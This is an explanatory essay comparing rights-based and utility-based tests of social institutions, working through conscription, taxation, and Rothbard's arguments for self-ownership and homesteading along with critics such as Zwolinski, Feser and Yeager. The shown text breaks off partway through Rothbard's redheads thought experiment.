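# Rights and utility as tests of social institutions, and whether well-being can justify rights

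## Two ways to judge a social institution

A social institution is a lasting set of rules and practices, such as property, taxation or punishment. Philosophers and economists mostly judge institutions by one of two tests. The first is the rights test, under which an institution is just only if it violates nobody's rights. The second is the utility test, under which an institution is good if people's lives go better with it than they would under the available alternatives. Both traditions are old, but one of the sharpest modern disputes between them was among free-market economists who agreed on many policies but disagreed about what justified them. Some of these economists took a third position, which John Stuart Mill had defended in the nineteenth century, that rights deserve firm respect because people live better when others respect their rights.

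Compulsory military service is a convenient first case because writers on several sides have argued about it and governments are bringing it back. Croatia's parliament restored it on 24 October 2025, seventeen years after its abolition, according to the Croatian Ministry of Defence's *Croatia Introduces Mandatory Military Service* (2025). Krupka, an analyst at *The Ukrainian Week*, counts at least ten European Union states with conscription.

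Murray Rothbard, an American economist and libertarian, applied the rights test in its strictest form. In the Mises Institute's edition of *Property and Exchange*, a chapter of his 1973 book *For a New Liberty*, he starts from the nonaggression principle that no one may start using or threatening force against another's person or property. He argues that each person has an absolute right to control his or her own body and that the state threatens force to make conscripts serve, so conscription is slavery, however many people approve of it. In an earlier article from the 1960s, which the Mises Institute's blog Power & Market reprints as *The Military Draft Is Slavery*, he asks by what right A, B, C and D decide that E must fight for their defence. If they feel threatened, they may fight or pay willing people to do it. Neither argument depends on how well a conscript army fights or what it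 costs.

Milton Friedman, the Chicago economist who led the public campaign against the American draft, wanted the same result but argued for it largely by adding up costs. *Slaves or Mercenaries* (Singleton 2014) describes the paper he gave at a conference in 1966. Friedman argued that the military budget hid a large part of the draft's cost, in reply to the objection that a volunteer army would need much higher pay. If a man would enlist for $6,000 a year and the army drafts him at $2,500 (invented figures), the army's accounts show $2,500, but the real cost is $6,000 because he bears the other $3,500 as a tax in kind. A draft also takes men who badly want to stay out, whereas a volunteer army gets the people who mind serving least. But Friedman also listed personal freedom among the advantages of a volunteer force, along with better-planned careers and a more effective army.

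Economists still make this comparison. The ifo Institute's *Economic Costs of Reintroducing Conscription or a Compulsory Social Year* (2024) uses a model to estimate the costs for Germany of having conscripts serve for one year at low pay. It compares this with a "market solution" that brings the armed forces the same extra labour without compulsion.

| Share of each age cohort serving | Fall in private consumption under conscription | Fall under the market solution |
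|---|---|---|
| 5% | €4 billion | €3 billion |
| 25% | €20 billion | €14 billion |
| 100% | €79 billion | €56 billion |

Hiring is between a quarter and a third cheaper. It also spreads the burden, whereas under the smallest conscription scheme conscripts lose 2.7% of their consumption and everyone else loses practically nothing. Since hiring and conscription supply the same labour, the economists could leave out the value of defence. Anyone comparing conscription with having no extra soldiers would have to include that value, and it might well decide the comparison. Friedrich Hayek, another free-market economist, accepted that conscription might be justified on roughly that ground. In a 1961 exchange that Singleton quotes, he wrote that such severe coercion might be necessary to ward off worse coercion by a foreign enemy.

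Rothbard complained that Friedman's allies opposed the draft on technical grounds and missed its "gross immorality", and that they conceded universal military training as an emergency reserve. His disagreement with them went beyond emphasis. Taxpayers fund the market solution, a volunteer army, and Rothbard held that taxation is robbery, so his test condemns both options in the table.

### Rights and the duties that match them

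A right is a claim on other people that places them under a duty. If Anna has a right that nobody enter her house, everyone else has a duty to stay out. A *negative* right requires others only to refrain from doing something to her, such as hitting her, robbing her or locking her up. A *positive* right requires somebody to provide her with a good or a service, such as schooling or a lawyer at her trial. Even closely related rights can differ in kind. Her right not to be assaulted is negative, but a right to have the police come if she is assaulted is positive, and other people have to pay for it.

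Much of the dispute over the draft depends on whether people have positive rights as well as negative ones. In Rothbard's view, a conscript has a negative right not to be forced to serve. If his neighbours have a positive right to protection from invasion, then somebody has a duty to provide it, and conscription might be a way to share that duty. Rothbard denied that they have such a right. He thought the only rights were self-ownership and the right to acquire unowned things by being the first to use or transform them.

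Rights also differ in where they come from. A *legal* right exists because a legal system recognises it. *Natural* rights, if there are any, belong to people by their nature, regardless of law or custom. In 1918 the United States Supreme Court refused to treat the draft as involuntary servitude and described military service as a citizen's "supreme and noble duty" (quoted in an Econlib post, 2011). The ruling settled whether American conscripts had a legal right to refuse, but it could not settle whether they had a natural one. Rothbard would have said that the court had merely approved a crime.

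### What well-being might be

The German economists measured consumption, but well-being is broader. It is how well a person's life goes for that person, and philosophers disagree about what it consists in. On one account, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and little suffering. On another, it goes well when the person's preferences are satisfied, whether or not this brings pleasure. A third account lists objective goods, such as friendship, knowledge and health, which benefit people even if they neither want nor enjoy them. Suppose a conscript wanted to stay at home but rather liked the barracks, and came out with a ruined knee and two lifelong friends. His year went well on the first account and badly on the second. On the third, the answer depends on how much the friendships matter compared with the damage to his health.

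The word "utility" hides these differences. Bentham used it for pleasure and pain, while economists usually mean satisfied preferences. Friedman's hidden tax is a preference measure, since it depends on the pay at which a man would choose to serve. But people's choices can be a poor guide to what is good for them. In *Rights, Contract, and Utility in Policy Espousal* (1985), Leland Yeager, an economist who defended the third position, repeats an example from the philosopher John Broome. Jane gives up an independent life to nurse her mother, out of a sense of duty that she absorbed from those around her. She chose freely, but it doesn't follow that the choice was best for her. Rothbard asked a related question in a Mises Daily essay: why should the good consist only in fulfilling people's desires, when argument and experience keep changing them? That is a fair challenge to the preference account,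 and someone who believes in objective goods can agree with it.

### Judging acts, judging rules

The utility test can apply to a single act or to a whole practice, and the answers may differ, as they did for American draft deferments in the early 1960s. Singleton reports that in 1962 the army called up only 76,000 men, while draft boards had deferred more than 430,000 for their studies or jobs and 1.3 million because they were fathers. Many of these deferments probably did some good individually, by letting a student finish a degree or keeping a father at home with his child. But young men knew the rules in advance and arranged their lives around them, which caused harm that nobody could have found by examining a single deferment. Friedman thought that students who would rather have been working, probably hundreds of thousands of them, were staying in college to avoid the draft, and that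 others were marrying too early.

Promises are a clearer example of the same point, which Yeager takes from a 1955 paper by the philosopher John Rawls. People make promises so that others can plan, and this works only if the promiser has given up the freedom to reconsider when the promise comes due. Someone who judges the practice of promising by its results therefore has good reason not to judge each promise that way. *Act utilitarianism* holds that the right act is always the one that produces the most total well-being. *Indirect utilitarianism* keeps well-being as the final standard but holds that people serve it best by keeping to rules, rights and habits.

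So there are three questions here, and writers on both sides run them together:

1. Which institutions are good?
2. What makes them good?
3. How should people decide what to do from day to day?

On the military draft, Friedman and Rothbard gave the same answer to the first question but disagreed sharply on the second. The third question is separate from both. A judge may treat a defendant's rights as non-negotiable in every case and also believe that such rights are worth having only because people live better under them. Yeager reports that Hayek favored following rules because a person deciding a single case happens to know only a few facts about it, so following the rule is often the better choice. Yeager added that others can plan more easily around people who act on known principles.

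Separating the questions weakens a well-known complaint about utilitarians. In *Property and Exchange* Rothbard wrote that a utilitarian cannot be "trusted" to maintain libertarian principle in every application, and he gave Friedman's many exceptions as proof. Even if he was right, his complaint is about how utilitarians behave, which matters to the third question, and not about what makes institutions good. Yeager replied more bluntly that it might be convenient if everyone accepted a doctrine of absolute rights, but that this is no evidence that the doctrine is true.

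### From Locke to Yeager

The natural-rights tradition that Rothbard joined goes back to John Locke, who argued in the late seventeenth century that everyone has "a property in his own person". Locke reasoned that because people own their labour, they come to own the unowned things they mix it with. On this view, property exists before government, and a government that seizes it does wrong even if its own laws permit the seizure.

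Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, thought the idea of natural rights was dangerous nonsense. His *Critique of the Doctrine of Inalienable, Natural Rights* attacks the Declaration of Rights that the French National Assembly issued during the Revolution. He argued that if "natural" means anything, it must mean the opposite of "legal", so a natural right would be one that people had before there was any government. But without government there is no law, and without law there is no security or property, only whatever a stronger neighbour allows. People in that condition have excellent reasons to wish for rights, but a reason for wishing for a right is not a right, any more than hunger is bread. Bentham called it "nonsense upon stilts" to add that these non-existent rights were "imprescriptible", meaning that no government may ever cancel them. He thought the Declaration was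 dangerous because it made insurrection a duty for every future citizen whenever any of its articles was breached.

Bentham's example of life without rights was the Aboriginal people of New South Wales, but they had customary law, including rules about who could use which land. People can evidently hold claims on one another without a state. This only partly supports Locke, because customary claims aren't natural rights either. Bentham's remark about hunger works against anyone who infers from a right's usefulness that it exists. It is weaker against someone who means by a natural right that other people already have a duty, whether or not a court enforces it. People who say that slaveholders wronged those they legally owned are usually claiming that such a duty existed, and they aren't confusing a wish with a fact.

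Bentham proposed to replace natural rights with his own test, under which lawmakers should maintain a right as long as it benefits society on the whole and abolish it when abolition would benefit society more. They should examine each right separately, at a given time and in given circumstances. Schofield (2003), in *Jeremy Bentham's 'Nonsense upon Stilts'*, notes that Bentham did not object to calling something a right if this expressed a moral claim founded on utility, though he preferred the phrase "securities against misrule".

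Ludwig von Mises, the Austrian economist who taught Rothbard, defended free markets on utilitarian grounds. According to *The Utilitarian Classical Liberalism of Ludwig von Mises and Its Libertarian Misreception* (2026), an article in the journal *Political Theory*, he wanted classical liberalism to stop relying on natural law altogether. The argument in Mises (1949), *Human Action*, starts from the facts that people produce more by dividing up work than by working alone, and that they can see this. Each person therefore has a selfish reason to keep the peace and respect the rules that make cooperation possible. Mises regarded law, morals and institutions as human inventions, to be judged only by their "expediency with regard to human welfare". He thought private property and tolerance met this standard. Mises Wire's *Mises and the Lockean Proviso* quotes him as recommending them "not because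 they are natural and just, but because they are beneficial".

This argument makes a strong case for cooperation over isolation, but it is a weaker guide to which rules of cooperation to adopt, since people divide labour under many different systems of property and tax. Mises also claimed that what an individual gives up for society is only an apparent and temporary sacrifice, because it later brings him greater advantages. But a conscript who dies at nineteen never receives those advantages. A utilitarian can reply that good rules improve everyone's chances beforehand, which is close to how Hayek put it but differs from Mises's claim.

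Rothbard kept much of his teacher's economics but replaced the ethics beneath it with self-ownership and Locke's account of property, and he concluded that the state itself fails this test. Barnett, who was part of the movement, recalls in *The Moral Foundations of Modern Libertarianism* that Rothbard's circle defended rights on purely moral grounds. Its members treated the good results of rights as a happy coincidence, though they mentioned those results in nearly every discussion of policy.

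Yeager's 1985 paper was a reply to this. He accepted that people have rights against coercion but denied that anyone can simply announce them. He argued that statements about rights are value judgments, which facts about human nature and how societies work can support or undermine. He judged an institution by whether it helps or hinders social cooperation, meaning peaceful dealings that benefit everyone involved, because people need such cooperation to pursue happiness in their own ways.

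### How rights and well-being may be related

Rights and well-being may be independent. Rights would then bind people whatever the consequences, and if countries that respect them also prosper, that would be welcome but would not justify the rights. Barnett ascribes this position to Rothbard's circle.

Alternatively, one test may derive from the other. Most writers who take this view derive rights from well-being. Bentham does so by examining each right on its merits, while Mill and Yeager rely on general rules. Well-being could also be derived from rights, if the satisfaction people get from violating someone's rights does not count towards their well-being at all.

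Rights and consequences may also each carry weight of their own. On the threshold view, rights have independent moral force but give way when the consequences of respecting them are bad enough. Barnett instead treats moral rights and consequences as checks on each other, like adding a column of figures from the top and then again from the bottom. Agreement between the two sums is a reason for confidence, and disagreement is a reason to look for the mistake. This is advice about how to find out which institutions are good, and people who disagree about what makes an institution good could all follow it.

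Someone's willingness to make exceptions to rights does not show which of these views they hold. Yeager derived rights from happiness but would not promise to observe them "even though the heavens should crumble", which sounds just like the threshold view. How someone would respond to different facts is more revealing. Suppose the German estimates were reversed and drafting a whole cohort cost €23 billion less than hiring the same labour. If rights are independent of well-being, the saving would not affect them. Someone who derives rights from well-being would have to reconsider whether a general right against compulsory service promotes it, although one estimate of consumption would hardly settle the question. Someone who holds the threshold view would have to decide whether saving less than €300 for each person in Germany is enough to justify taking a year from every young adult there.

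## How Rothbard derives rights from self-ownership

Rothbard's test condemns conscription and taxation only if people have the rights he says they have. He argued for those rights several times, in nearly the same words. *Property and Exchange*, the 1973 chapter in the Mises Institute edition, is the best-known version, and the Mises Institute's *Justice and Property Rights*, an essay from about the same time, is a shorter one. Rothbard (1982), in *The Ethics of Liberty*, gave the argument at greater length, starting from Robinson Crusoe alone on his island. Taken together, the three texts contain this derivation:

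1. Human beings have no instincts that tell them how to live. Each of them has to learn, think and choose in order to survive and prosper.
2. Only individuals can think and choose, and violence stops them from acting on their choices. So each person needs to be free from other people's violence.
3. So each person has an absolute right to control his or her own body (self-ownership).
4. People cannot live without using material things. Whoever first uses or transforms an unowned thing becomes its owner (homesteading).
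5. An owner may exchange a thing or give it away, and the recipient then owns it just as fully.
6. So the nonaggression principle holds, and the property it protects is whatever people have acquired in these ways.

Rothbard calls the nonaggression principle an axiom, but it comes last in his reasoning. If X pulls a watch off Y's wrist, a passer-by cannot tell whether X is robbing Y or taking back his own watch, because that depends on who owns it. Zwolinski (2024), in *Libertarianism, Oversimplified*, concludes that nobody can identify aggression without first knowing who owns what. Rothbard in effect agrees, since he later names self-ownership and homesteading as the two axioms of his system.

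### From needing freedom to having a right to it

Rothbard's Crusoe arrives on his island and has to learn which plants he can eat and how to make a net. He can act on what he learns because his mind commands his body. Rothbard describes this command as a natural fact and also calls it Crusoe's "natural ownership over his self". But control is different from a right, which is a claim on other people. Crusoe would control his arms even if he were the only person alive, and a thief controls the purse he has stolen without having a right to it.

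Zwolinski, a philosopher who, like Rothbard, favors free markets, first made this objection on a blog in 2012. The economist Walter Block (2025), in *Contra Matt Zwolinski on Murray Rothbard on Ownership and Property*, replied that the thief is the owner in fact (*de facto*), though not by right (*de jure*). Zwolinski (2026), in *Freedom, Property, and Self-ownership in Rothbardian Libertarianism*, answered that this concedes the point. He is right, because Rothbard needs Crusoe to own himself by right, and the island story establishes only that he owns himself in fact.

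The second premise, that people need freedom from violence to live, gives the argument more support, but a need does not obviously create a right. Zwolinski observes that people need food at least as much, yet Rothbard denies that anyone owes it to them. One could reply that a right to food is positive and a right to freedom negative, but Zwolinski answers that this describes the difference without explaining why it matters. Rothbard can't appeal to a general presumption against interference to explain it, because that is what he is trying to prove.

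*The Ethics of Liberty* contains a better reply. Rothbard argues that a natural right must hold for everyone at all times, and that in many times and places nobody could have provided three square meals a day for all. But people can always refrain from attacking one another. This explains why a right to freedom is at least a possible natural right, but it doesn't show that people have it. It also doesn't rule out every duty to help, since the rule "pull a drowning person out of the water if you can do it safely" applies to everyone at all times too.

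Rothbard also tries to prove that life is an objective value. He argues that Crusoe acts immorally if he knowingly eats poisonous mushrooms for a thrill, because life is good, and anyone who denies this affirms it by staying alive. But a person might stay alive out of habit, or to finish a book, without thinking that life is the highest value. And even if Crusoe must value his own life, and so has a reason to avoid the mushrooms, that doesn't yet give Friday, the second man on the island, a reason to leave Crusoe's berries alone.

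The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan thinks Rothbard should not have appealed to nature. On his blog, Bet On It, he objects that anything people do is natural, including murder, and that it is silly to support the obvious claim that murder is wrong with an obscure claim about human nature. The philosopher John Hospers made a similar complaint in *Rothbards Liberty Reviewed* (1982). Almost every ethical theory condemns wanton killing, but he could not see what natural law implied about euthanasia or cruelty to animals.

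### How absolute the right can be

An absolute right is harder still to derive. Interference does not always harm the person interfered with, since parents help their children survive by pulling them away from hot stoves. Caplan, on Bet On It, asks whether breathing on another person violates an absolute right of self-ownership. Presumably it does not, but then the right must permit some unwanted contact, and self-ownership alone does not determine how much. Feser (2010), in *Reply to Block on Libertarianism is Unique*, gives this sort of vagueness as one reason he stopped deriving libertarianism from self-ownership.

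Hospers, who had been the Libertarian Party's first presidential candidate, raised the harder case of "Typhoid Mary" carriers. These women infected people just by being near them, and the authorities locked them up for life even though they had committed no crime. Hospers thought social utility plainly justified this, but he saw no way for Rothbard to accept that justification.

Block (2015), in *Natural Rights, Human Rights, and Libertarianism*, keeps the right absolute by narrowing what it governs. He holds that someone who shoves a stranger out of the path of a truck has violated the stranger's rights, but he calls this a "good" violation, for which the stranger may still demand a penalty. This position is consistent, but it turns the nonaggression principle into a rule about who is liable to punishment, so a bystander deciding whether to shove needs some other guidance.

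### The argument by elimination

In his second argument for self-ownership, Rothbard supposes that people do not own themselves and asks who does. He allows only two answers. Either one class of people, A, owns another class, B, or everyone owns an equal share of everyone else. Under the second answer, each person in a world of two billion would own one two-billionth of every other.

Rothbard rejects the rule that one class, A, may own another class, B, because it treats the members of B as subhuman although they are human, which he considers a contradiction. He also argues that it lets A live as parasites on what B produces, when human life depends on production and exchange. *The Ethics of Liberty* adds that a genuine ethic must apply the same rule to everyone, which "the Hohenzollerns may rule everybody else" does not do.

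Rothbard has three complaints about equal shares:

- It is absurd to say that people own part of everyone else but do not own themselves.
- Nobody could do anything without everyone else's permission, so the human race would quickly perish. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, in his introduction to the 1998 edition of *The Ethics of Liberty*, adds that people who don't own their vocal cords could not even give permission.
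- Nobody can keep watch over billions of co-owned people. A small group would end up doing it in everyone's name, and the result would be class ownership again.

The objections to equal shares are mostly good, although the first is mistaken, because people would also own a small share of themselves under that scheme. The argument against class ownership reaches the right conclusion, but its reasoning is doubtful. Feser (2009), in *Rothbard revisited*, points out that a slaveholder could admit that slaves are fully human and still claim that some humans may own others. The claim is monstrous, but it contradicts itself only if all humans have the same natural rights, which is what the argument was meant to establish. Parasitism doesn't make life impossible either, since slave societies lasted for centuries.

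The larger problem is that Rothbard leaves out other possibilities, such as the philosopher George Mavrodes's suggestion that nobody owns anybody. Rothbard answered in a footnote that ownership "signifies range of control", so without it nobody could do anything and the human race would vanish. Feser replies that animals have not vanished, though by Rothbard's own account they have no rights and so own nothing. One of Rothbard's defenders proposed that "ownership" means a right to control one's body. But people who lacked that right could still move their arms, so lacking it would not make them die out. Rothbard needs ownership to mean physical control when he predicts extinction and a right when he draws his conclusion.

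Feser also mentions the possibility, which Rothbard could have found in Locke, that human beings belong to God. Locke combined this idea with a limited self-ownership that permits neither suicide nor selling oneself into slavery.

Limited self-ownership doesn't depend on theology, however. Zwolinski describes a woman who has strong rights over her body but must help others in dire emergencies, or who may sell her labour but not her kidneys, or who works as she likes and pays a modest tax on her income. He adds that most people in most societies hold views like these. In his texts, Rothbard gives one argument against them: since a world without self-ownership would mean death for the human race, "any steps in that direction" must be bad for people too. This doesn't follow, because something that is deadly in large amounts, such as salt, can be harmless in small ones.

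Block tries to fit limited self-ownership into Rothbard's scheme as a version of equal shares with different percentages, in which each person might own 99% of himself and everyone else the remaining 1%. He adds that because someone is always in dire need, none of us could call our lives our own. Zwolinski replies that most theories limit the duty to help by distance, cost and ability, and that the structure of rights matters at least as much as the percentages. A drowning man may have a claim to ten minutes of a passer-by's time without having any say in what she eats.

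Block also objects that intermediate cases do not abolish the basic categories, just as ambidextrous people do not abolish left- and right-handedness. That would be a fair defence of a classification, but Rothbard is arguing by elimination. Showing that a man isn't left-handed doesn't prove that he is right-handed, because he may be ambidextrous.

David Gordon gives the best reply on Rothbard's behalf in *Zwolinski Tries to Take Rothbard to the Mat*. He says that Rothbard meant to list the possible theories of ownership, not every way a society might hand out bundles of rights. It would be silly to object to homesteading on the grounds that the second or third person to work a piece of land might own it instead, because nobody has a reason for such a rule. Likewise, anyone who proposes limited self-ownership needs a principled account of where the limits fall.

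Gordon is right to ask for a principle, but people do offer principles for limited self-ownership, such as the great need of the person in danger and the small burden on the rescuer, or the general benefits of a rule. These may be mistaken, but they aren't arbitrary in the way that ownership by the third user is. Rothbard meant to establish his theory by eliminating the alternatives, and elimination is no longer enough once he has to compare it with rivals on their merits. I think Caplan is about right that the three scenarios help to clarify people's moral intuitions but ignore "an infinity of hybrid scenarios".

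### The sculptor and the homesteader

Even if people own their bodies, they also need other things, so Rothbard has to explain how people come to own those too. He begins with a sculptor who has turned clay into a statue, setting aside for now who owned the clay. Either the sculptor owns the statue, or some other group may take it from him, or everyone in the world owns an equal share. Few people would deny the statue to the sculptor, who made it with his own ideas and energy.

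Rothbard then applies the same argument to the people who dug the clay and made the tools. They also transformed natural materials, so they owned their products and could sell them. He traces ownership back in this way to whoever first used the land. He argues that a homesteader who clears, fences or cultivates unused soil has changed it just as the sculptor changed the clay, and therefore owns it.

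Rothbard limits the claim to what the person has actually used. If Crusoe lands on an empty continent and declares it his, he owns only the part he works. A man who walks around the edge of a territory gains at most the boundary line. Hospers thought other cases were less clear, such as whether someone owns a piece of wilderness because he keeps it wild and guards it with dogs, or because he purifies the polluted air above it. It is also unclear whether hunting gives people the land or only the animals. People can't settle such questions by appealing to labour until they agree on what counts as labour and how far its effects reach.

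The nineteenth-century American economist Henry George accepted most of this reasoning but did not extend it to land. He argued that people should own what they produce, but that nobody produced the earth. Suppose wild land would rent for $600 a year, and for $1,000 after a farmer drained it. The drainage accounts for only $400 of that rent, so George's followers usually want the farmer to keep the farm but pay the other $600 to the community each year.

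Rothbard's main answer is that nobody creates matter. The sculptor did not create clay and the steelmaker did not create iron, so if transforming a thing is enough to make them its owners, it is enough for the farmer too. But the sculptor owns the sculpture only if the clay was his to use. Rothbard accepts this in *Justice and Property Rights*, from the Mises Institute. In his example, a man who innocently buys a stolen car and fits a new radio may take out the radio but must return the car, and he loses any improvement he can't undo. Labour therefore gives title to a thing only if nobody else already has a claim to it, and George argued that everybody has a claim to the land.

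Rothbard replies that land nobody has used is "in the real sense owned and controlled by no one". He again treats control and ownership as the same thing, but George's argument did not require all of humanity to have controlled the land in Iowa.

Some of Rothbard's other answers are stronger:

- **Talents.** Nature also gave people their talents, health and beauty. If natural origin makes land common property, why not these? A Georgist can answer that one person's good voice leaves other people's voices alone, whereas a fence keeps them off the field.
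- **Inseparability.** Labour mixes inextricably with land, so a farmer who cannot own the land cannot fully own the wheat either. This is true of the soil, but less so of its price. The $600 and the $400 are separate sums, although an assessor might struggle to estimate them in a city where no wild land remains.
- **Remote claims.** Rothbard finds it hard to see why a newborn Pakistani baby should own a share of a wheat field that someone has just made in Iowa. Many readers will agree with him. A baby born in Iowa after other people have taken all the land is a harder case.
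- **Administration.** Billions of people cannot jointly manage every acre, so a few officials would do it. Georgists could let farmers manage the land and collect only its rent, but Rothbard would object to the collectors.

Homesteading may still be a reasonable practical rule, because land needs somebody to look after it and the first user is often an obvious choice. But this justification is separate from the claim that his labour gives him the whole value of the land for ever.

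### Exchange, gifts and the finished test

The rights to exchange property and give it away follow more easily. If one man owns wheat and another owns fish, they may swap, and each then fully owns what he receives. A teacher may likewise sell her labour to a farmer. Some people ask what a rich man's child has done to deserve an inheritance. Rothbard answers that what matters is the giver's right to give it. If the baseball player Roberto Clemente owns his earnings, he may give them to anyone he likes, including his baby.

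Rothbard holds that people can sell their labour but not their will, which may later change, so no one may enforce a contract of slavery. This limit is sensible, but it means that even his "full" self-ownership does not let people dispose of themselves as they can dispose of a watch.

To apply Rothbard's test to an institution, one traces each person's property back through gifts and exchanges to its first user and asks whether anyone has used or threatened force against its owner. Rothbard reduces other rights to property rights. In the Mises Institute's text of *Property and Exchange*, a man who falsely shouts "fire" in a crowded theatre violates property rights rather than abusing a right of free speech. A customer who does this breaks the terms on which the owner let him in, while an owner who does it cheats his customers.

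Zwolinski objects that a society could pass this test and still look like a dictatorship. A single company might legitimately buy whole cities and tell its tenants how to dress and what to read. Zwolinski argues that Rothbard would have to call these tenants free, though he does not predict that free markets would produce such cities. Gordon asks why Rothbard would not count the freedom to choose one's clothes and reading as part of self-ownership. But Rothbard says there is no right of free speech apart from property rights, so it is hard to see how he could defend a tenant whose lease forbids newspapers.

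### Taxation under the test

Suppose a nurse earns $4,000 a month and the government takes $1,000 of it (again, invented figures). She owns her body and therefore her labour. She sold that labour to a clinic for money the clinic had received from its patients, so the money is hers. The government demands a quarter of it and will punish her if she refuses, although she has attacked nobody. This is a threat of force against her justly acquired property, which the nonaggression principle forbids, so Rothbard calls taxation robbery. For him, it makes no difference whether the money pays for a palace or a children's hospital, or how many voters approved.

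Rothbard rejects the claim that the nurse has agreed to pay her taxes, and invites anyone who believes it to stop paying and see what happens. Block rejects the comparison with club dues because citizens never signed a contract to join. He says that telling the nurse to leave the country if she dislikes its taxes assumes that the government is entitled to set the terms for living there. A landlord may tell a tenant to pay or leave, but only because he owns the building, and on Rothbard's account no government has homesteaded the territory it rules.

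The claim that all $4,000 belongs to her is weaker. Zwolinski suggests that people may have a right to sell their labour without having a right to its full market value. Nearly everyone agrees that the nurse owns herself in the sense that rules out slavery, but this doesn't settle whether anyone may tax her wages. Here Rothbard needs the absolute version of self-ownership, which the argument by elimination failed to establish.

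Caplan prefers a different argument that is also in Rothbard's chapter. Almost everyone would call it wrong for a private person to take a quarter of the nurse's pay by threats, so defenders of taxation must explain why officials may do it. Because it starts from this shared judgment, the argument needs no theory of human nature. But Caplan insists that ordinary morality also has exceptions, and he thinks anyone who can't find plausible ones isn't trying hard enough. Hospers offers one by asking whether people attacked by a stronger country, with no voluntary system of defence yet in place, should refuse a tax-funded army and accept annihilation.

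### Where survival and prosperity enter

Rothbard writes that he would support free markets even if a despotism turned out to be more productive, because his main reason for supporting them is moral. Yet he uses claims about survival and prosperity as premises at several points.

| Point in the argument | Premise about survival or prosperity | What would remain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Need for freedom | People must think and choose to survive and prosper | The fact that people control their bodies |
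| Against class ownership | Parasitism violates an economic requirement for life | The appeals to common humanity and to one rule for all |
| Against equal shares | Nobody could act, so humanity would perish | The charge of absurdity and the prediction of a ruling class |
| Against no ownership | Humanity would vanish | Nothing |
| Homesteading | People survive only by using and transforming things | Intuitions about the sculptor |

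Yeager thought premises like these made the derivation tacitly utilitarian, but they do not have to, because an argument can start from what each person needs to live and never add up everyone's well-being. Rothbard's phrase "best for man and his life on earth" could mean the good of each individual or of people in general.

His imaginary despotism makes the question harder, because if people could prosper under it, they would not need freedom from violence to prosper, and the second premise would be false. Rothbard could answer that by prosperity he means the life proper to a reasoning being, which no despot could provide however much his subjects produced. He would then need to explain why such a life benefits people who would rather have material goods.

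## Rothbard's objections to judging institutions by utility

The utility test might still be a poor way to judge institutions even if Rothbard failed to derive absolute rights. He made four objections to it, aimed mainly at other defenders of the free market, including Mises. In *Property and Exchange*, from the Mises Institute, he grants that everyone should study the consequences of rival systems, but he objects that utilitarians consider only consequences.

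### Whether an act can be bad in itself

Utilitarians judge an act or a rule by whether its consequences are good or bad. Rothbard asks why people may judge the consequences but not the act itself. A lie, for example, might hurt nobody and still be bad because it is a lie.

Gordon (2024), in *For a New Liberty after Fifty Years*, thinks this is a good question but doubts that it is a strong objection. Consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are, can include the badness of the act itself in the calculation. He quotes the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who notes that consequentialists can count false belief as bad in itself, so that a lie is bad in one respect even when it causes no pain. This view is still utilitarian if false beliefs make a person's life go worse, as they might on the objective account of well-being. But if a lie is bad even when nobody's life goes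 worse, well-being is no longer the only standard.

Counting each killing as an extra loss would not give Rothbard the firm rule he wants against killing innocent people. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 500 units, on top of whatever the victim loses. Killing one bystander to stop a gang from killing five people would still improve the total, because there would be one killing instead of five. Gordon makes a related point in the Mises Institute's *Rothbard on Utilitarianism*: a utilitarian who includes the badness of killing in his sum still hasn't asked whether killing is permissible at all.

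In *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard prohibits violence against innocent people whatever the motive, even if the person using it is starving. Jones may chase the thief Smith, but he may not spray machine-gun fire into a crowd to catch him or force anyone to join the chase. This prohibition is a side constraint, a limit on what one may do to a person even to prevent more violations of the same kind. But Rothbard's question about acts is no reason to prefer a side constraint to counting each violation as one more harm in the sum.

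The question also shows only that acts *might* be bad in themselves. A utilitarian can answer that he has looked for something wrong with a harmless lie and found nothing. Yeager suspects that people who condemn an act by intuition are responding to consequences they haven't spelled out. To persuade him, Rothbard needs a case in which the consequences look good but the act is still plainly wrong.

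### Whether utilitarians can keep to a principle

Rothbard also complains that utilitarians treat any principle as a tendency that they may override whenever they choose. He blames this habit for the decline of laissez-faire in nineteenth-century England, where the Radicals kept the policy but based it on utility instead of natural rights. He faults Friedman for making exceptions on the police, the army, schools, taxes, welfare, antitrust law and money.

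Mill may be a better example. Eshelman (1993), in *Ludwig von Mises on Principle*, quotes him as saying that people have a right to equal treatment "except when some recognized social expediency requires the reverse". Mill also thought that a person could have a duty to steal medicine or kidnap the only qualified doctor to save a life. Some philosophers say that utilitarians like Mill give rules enough weight to resist erosion, but Eshelman thinks such exceptions seem to make the rules collapse.

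The charge is only partly right as history, though. In the Mises Institute's *Utilitarian Free-Market Economics*, a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard himself calls Mises, a utilitarian, the most uncompromising advocate of laissez-faire among twentieth-century economists. Mises did make an exception for conscription, but Eshelman notes that Herbert Spencer, who believed in natural rights, defended it on similar grounds. Yeager thinks no doctrine automatically rules out bad interventions, so libertarians have to argue against them.

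Caplan has nearly the opposite worry from Rothbard, who expected utilitarians to give up good policies too easily. On Econlib (2013), Caplan accuses consequentialists of stretching the truth. He suspects they do so to keep their policies, because their policy views are so similar before and after they study philosophy and social science.

Making exceptions also isn't obviously a fault. Friedman's exceptions were damaging only if they were mistakes, and someone who doubts Rothbard's theory of rights needs a further reason to think they were. Consistency can also lead to troubling results. Hospers reports that Rothbard would not let a court compel anyone to testify, even if the testimony would save the defendant's life. Hospers admits that Rothbard is consistent, but suggests that results like this might lead one to rethink the principle.

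Absolutists can't entirely avoid weighing outcomes either. A critic on Econlib points out that every system of criminal justice foreseeably punishes some innocent people, and that even a private protection agency would never punish anyone if it insisted on complete certainty. Rothbard would make people liable for their mistakes. According to Hospers, he thought police who search a house on suspicion and find nothing should themselves face arrest. That rule assigns liability for a mistake, but it doesn't determine how sure the agency must be before it acts. To decide that, someone has to compare the harm of wrongful punishment with the harm of letting criminals go.

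Rothbard's complaint contains a useful warning. People who feel free to make exceptions to rules will probably make too many, especially in their own favour, as Yeager also says. But utilitarians can heed this warning by keeping firmly to rules.

### The redheads

Rothbard imagines a society that believes all redheads are agents of the Devil and executes every one it finds. There are very few redheads, and everyone else greatly enjoys the executions. He thinks a utilitarian might have to approve of the executions, while a believer in natural rights would oppose them however much pleasure they gave.

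Rothbard gives no figures, but suppose that a million spectators gain 0.01 units of well-being each and five victims lose 1,000 units each:

1,000,000 × 0.01 − 5 × 1,000 = 10,000 − 5,000 = +5,000

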